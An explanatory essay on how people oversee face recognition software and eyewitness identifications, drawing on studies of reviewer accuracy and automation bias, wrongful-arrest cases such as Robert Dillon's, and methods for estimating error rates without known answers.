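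### Fillers for forensic examiners

Psychologists have proposed a similar check for examiners who compare fingerprints or other traces. Normally an examiner compares the print from a crime scene with a single print that they know is the suspect's. In an *evidence lineup*, also called the filler-control method, the examiner also receives fillers, which are prints from people known to be innocent, and isn't told which print is the suspect's. A match to a filler is a known error, and a laboratory can use these errors to estimate how often its examiners wrongly match innocent suspects.

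As in an eyewitness lineup, fillers protect an innocent suspect but don't make examiners any better at comparing prints. The extra comparisons also take time. An examiner who picks a filler when the suspect's print was the right one has missed a guilty person, so the method makes a reported match more trustworthy but may make a failure to match less so. And if a computer found the suspect by searching millions of prints, a laboratory would struggle to find equally similar fillers, as police do when they build a lineup from a face search.

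Fingerprint examiners already work from computer-generated lists, and the order of a list affects their decisions. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled the results before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often called it a match, whether or not it was one. Some examiners now recommend removing the scores and shuffling every list, which takes much less work than adding fillers.

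### How well people check a candidate list

Police forces and passport offices usually rely on a person to catch face recognition software's mistakes. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested how well this works with real Australian passport photographs. For each applicant, the software searched more than a million photographs and returned the eight most similar faces. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to find the applicant or say that none of the eight was right.

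| Who checked the lists | People tested | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who check such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Always answering "none of these" would have scored 50 percent, slightly more than the untrained participants or the ordinary passport officers did. The officers checked about 60 lists a day in their normal work, but officers with more years in the job were no more accurate.

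The task was hard in ways that a police search might not be. Adults had aged by almost ten years on average between the two photographs, a third of the applicants were children, and participants had only 18 seconds for each list. But the photographs were good-quality passport pictures rather than surveillance stills. Errors were also common when the applicant was not on the list, and ageing can't have caused those. White and colleagues think errors were common because software searching a million faces finds more confusing look-alikes than a researcher choosing faces by hand. A more accurate search engine would not remove this problem.

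The examiners wrongly picked somebody less often than the other groups but missed just as many true matches. With only seven examiners, the study can't show whether their training helped or whether people with a talent for faces had stayed in the job. Talent clearly matters, because in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven *super-recognizers*, people with exceptional natural ability, judged 76 percent of candidate lists correctly, compared with 69 percent for forensic examiners and 46 percent for students. It therefore seems better to choose reviewers by testing them than by relying on experience, but even the best group misjudged about one list in four.

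A specialist's confidence may also be informative. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports that both groups had some insight into their own accuracy. Examiners used all of a seven-point scale, whereas super-recognizers mostly gave highly confident answers, so an overseer should not assume that "certain" means the same from both.

### When the reviewer knows the computer's answer

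A reviewer usually knows that the software has already suggested a match. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested whether knowing this affects people's judgments. They asked 376 volunteers to judge whether pairs of difficult photographs showed the same person, and analysed the answers of 343. Some volunteers saw only the photographs. The others also saw a label, supposedly from a computer or another person, that said "same person" or "different people". For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the other, so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

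| Label beside the photographs | Same-person pairs accepted (hits) | Different-person pairs accepted (false alarms) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 |

The labels changed how similar two faces had to look before volunteers accepted a match. The labels did not reliably change how well volunteers could tell matches from non-matches (discriminability, or d′), so the volunteers were still looking at the faces. A label from a computer had about the same influence as one from a person, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement than the computer's.

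Volunteers accepted 19 of every 100 false matches without a label and 25 when the faces were labeled "same person," so most of their errors can't be attributed to the label. They were 3.7 times as likely to answer "same" for a true match as for a false one without the label, and 2.9 times as likely with it. In both cases, an untrained reviewer's agreement adds only moderate support to a difficult match.

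A reviewer can reasonably give some weight to accurate software. But if a detective then treats the software's result and the reviewer's agreement as separate evidence, the detective counts the software's result twice, because it influenced the reviewer. The same double counting happens when a witness becomes more confident after learning whom the police suspect, and the detective treats that added confidence as separate evidence.

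In other experiments the labels had more influence. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, found that people were generally less accurate with a wrong label than when the computer gave no answer. According to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, those participants followed the labels even when told to ignore them. Time pressure makes the problem worse, as that paper's title indicates. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that reviewers also depended more on the software when masks hid part of the face. People therefore rely on the computer most when the comparison is hard, which is also when the computer is more likely to be wrong.

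Software can still help people overall. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that the software helped people notice rare impostors, though it could also bias them. A person and a computer together do better than either alone only if the person corrects the computer's errors and accepts its answer when they are wrong themselves. The few experiments on this found that people are far from perfect at it.

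It is safer for the reviewer to judge the photographs before seeing any score, and for someone else to combine the reviewer's judgement with the system's. Howard and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues in which combining independent judgements in this way improved accuracy.

Stewart and Kukucka's experiment more closely resembled a police search. They asked 149 people to compare a robber's face from surveillance footage with three candidates, all presumably innocent, who were randomly assigned "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the candidate with 98 as most similar to the robber, at 4.2 out of 7 compared with 3.2 for the one with 84, but they were no more likely to identify that candidate as the robber.

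More worryingly, 110 of the 149 participants picked one of the three innocent people, and only 37 said that none of them was the robber. In a second task with different faces, people most often picked whichever candidate supposedly had convictions for similar crimes. The participants were untrained and most failed an attention check, so a police unit should do better. But the study gives a good reason to hide criminal records from whoever compares the faces.

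### Robert Dillon's arrest

In November 2023 a man tried to lure a 12-year-old girl at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. According to the complaint described in *AI Facial Recognition Technology Under Scrutiny in Florida Lawsuit*, investigators photographed surveillance footage playing on a computer screen with a mobile phone, then submitted the photos for a face search. The search returned Robert Dillon of Fort Myers as a "93% match".

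News reports say the search used FACES, which the Pinellas County sheriff runs for hundreds of Florida police departments. But the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) mentions FACES only as one of the systems available to the Jacksonville sheriff, so the search may have used a different one.

Police then put Dillon's photograph in a lineup. A restaurant employee picked him, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. But the outlet's article from the previous year, *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*, mentions two witnesses. Either way, the lineup relied on resemblance, as the facial recognition match had, so an innocent look-alike could easily be picked.

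Better evidence was available. The man in the footage was a regular at the restaurant, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and had told police he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. A search of licence plate records found no sign of his car near the scene. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), police left these facts out of their warrant application.

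These facts don't depend on anyone's face, so they could reveal an error that the software and the witness shared. Suppose, with invented figures, that only 1 percent of the restaurant's regulars live that far away, but 80 percent of the look-alikes in a statewide database do. Dillon's address is then 80 times as likely if he is innocent as if he is guilty. If the search and lineup had justified 95 percent confidence in his guilt, the address alone would reduce it to 19 percent.

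Police arrested Dillon in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the case after he sent them text messages showing that he was at work when the crime happened, and he sued in June 2026. Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* describes the reply from the Pinellas sheriff's office. The office says that results are never "matches", that the case reflects "a people problem", and that only the officer who found grounds for an arrest is responsible. It also says it had an agreement requiring Jacksonville Beach police to train officers before they used the system.

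The office is right that a search result alone doesn't justify an arrest. But showing officers a number like 93 percent encourages them to treat the result as a match, regardless of their training.

### Baltimore and Milton Keynes

In October 2025 an AI system that watches school cameras for guns raised an alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. It had mistaken a crisp packet held by a 16-year-old student, Taki Allen, for a gun. The school district's security staff saw no weapon in the image and cancelled the alert. The principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support, and armed officers handcuffed Allen. The reviewers were right, but their decision did not stop the police response. A human check protects people only if nobody can act on an alert until the reviewer has decided.

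Reviewers can also make a mistake and then correct it when they get a better look. British police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary in Milton Keynes after a search of the national police database linked his photograph to a surveillance still. His solicitor, Gould, writes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that officers had reviewed the match before the arrest and seem to have noticed only that both men looked Asian. Choudhury lived more than 100 miles away in Southampton, and his photograph was over four years old. Police had it on file only because of an earlier wrongful arrest.

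According to a lawyer who is suing the police, the officers who came to interview Choudhury quickly agreed that he was not the man in the picture, but he spent almost ten hours in custody before police released him. If this account is accurate, anyone who compared the pictures carefully or obtained a recent photograph before the arrest could have seen the evidence that later freed him. The distance was another reason for doubt, as it was in Dillon's case.

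### Judging a witness by the viewing conditions

An overseer may also know that the witness stood far away or that the light was bad. Semmler and colleagues' shifting-standard account implies that a poor view should reduce trust in a hesitant witness more than in a very confident one, because the very confident witness has already allowed for it.

*Do Evaluators of Eyewitness Evidence Believe Highly Confident Eyewitnesses are Poorly Calibrated* (Lebensfeld, 2022) describes three studies in which people read about crimes and judged the witnesses. Learning that a witness had a poor view reduced people's trust most when the witness was highly confident, until they believed highly and moderately confident witnesses about equally. Jury instructions did not remove this effect, and expert testimony only weakened it. Lebensfeld suspected that people see a confident witness with a poor view as overconfident.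 A new experiment didn't support this explanation, possibly because it failed to change how well calibrated participants thought the witnesses were.

Confident witnesses in the distance experiments were less accurate after a very poor view, which justifies giving their confidence somewhat less weight. But treating a confident witness like a hesitant one discards useful information in all but the worst conditions.

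People could wrongly trust a high score that software produces by comparing two badly blurred photographs. Intuition is unreliable even for witnesses, so an overseer would do better to check how often high scores were right on similar images.

### What witnesses say about their choice

People who watch a witness make an identification are only moderately good at judging whether it is correct. In an experiment reported in *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context* (Helm and Chen, 2025), 487 Americans watched recordings of witnesses who had seen a video of a laptop theft and picked somebody from a lineup. They believed 78 percent of the correct identifications and 37 percent of the false ones. At these rates, if half of the identifications were correct, 68 percent of the ones they believed would be correct.

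Helm and Chen gave some participants a standard warning that a convincing witness can be wrong. Others learned how accurate witnesses generally are at low, moderate and high confidence, from figures based on Wixted and Wells's review. Neither instruction made a significant difference. The more successful participants referred more often to what witnesses said about their view, their attention and the difficulty of the choice. Professionals may be no better. *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure* describes three earlier Dutch experiments with lineup administrators, whose ratings predicted accuracy in two experiments but not in the third.

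Ayala, Smith and Wells (2025), in *Beyond the confidence-accuracy relation*, found that a witness's confidence, speed and stated reasons each helped to predict accuracy, and that all three together predicted it best. They trained a computer program to separate the explanations of accurate witnesses from those of mistaken ones. Accurate witnesses tended to use absolute language, such as "that's him", while mistaken witnesses tended to use relative language, such as "he looks the closest". Jennifer Thompson said that Ronald Cotton looked "the most like" her attacker, which by this standard was a warning sign.

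Seale-Carlisle, Grabman and Dodson (2022), in *The language of accurate and inaccurate eyewitnesses*, showed that a witness's words help predict accuracy even when the numerical confidence rating is known. Greenspan and Heaton, in *Assessing Verbal Eyewitness Confidence Statements Using Natural Language Processing*, used a language model to rate how confident statements sounded, and its ratings predicted accuracy about as well as the witnesses' own numbers. Vague wording also helped predict accuracy. Judging accuracy from wording may work less well for witnesses who are bad with faces, since Grabman, in *Understanding Verbal Confidence Statements*, found that their wording distinguishes right from wrong choices less clearly.

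The reason a witness gives for an identification can also mislead listeners. Lebensfeld describes experiments in which people trusted a witness less after a remark like "I remember his eyes", especially if the witness was very confident. *Can AI-Assistance Improve Evaluations of Eyewitness Lineup Identifications?* reports that advice from a computer can remove this bias, but the effect depended on how useful people thought the advice was. An overseer who uses such a tool has another machine judgement to assess, so the tool needs its own tests on witnesses unlike those in its training data.

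Unlike a face recognizer, a conversational model will give reasons on request. But an overseer shouldn't assume that absolute language from a model means the same thing as it does from a witness unless somebody has tested this on pictures with known answers.

### Estimating accuracy without the answers

Often nobody knows which of a system's past matches were right. Police lineups have the same problem, and Wixted and Mickes dealt with it by fitting a signal-detection model to witnesses' choices. Machine-learning engineers also have methods for estimating a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled pictures.

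A common method uses a model's confidence to estimate how often it will be wrong on new pictures. Suppose a model gets 100 out of 1,000 labelled pictures wrong, and its confidence is below 70 percent on exactly 100 of the 1,000. The engineers then use 70 percent as a cut-off. If 250 out of 1,000 new pictures fall below it, they estimate that the model will get 25 percent of the new pictures wrong. This works only if confidence falls as much as accuracy does. In ordinary image classifiers, confidence usually falls too slowly as pictures get worse, so the estimate will tend to be too optimistic when the overseer most needs it.

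Engineers can also compare two models. If the models match the same photograph to different people, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 12 percent of photographs, their average error rate must be at least 6 percent. It could be much higher, because the models may make the same mistake. Pangelinan and colleagues used agreement among copies of a recognizer to predict whether the person sought was in the database. But copies with the same design and training data may all match a photograph to the same look-alike.

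These methods estimate an error rate for a whole set of pictures and can't show which match is wrong. They also depend on assumptions that are hard to check without some correct answers. White and colleagues suggest testing human reviewers more directly, by slipping known matches into the candidate lists they check at work. Adding lists known to contain no match would measure false identifications. If a reviewer wrongly names somebody in 5 percent of such lists, a test with 400 of them would usually produce between 12 and 28 errors, which would let a supervisor distinguish that reviewer from one who is wrong half the time.
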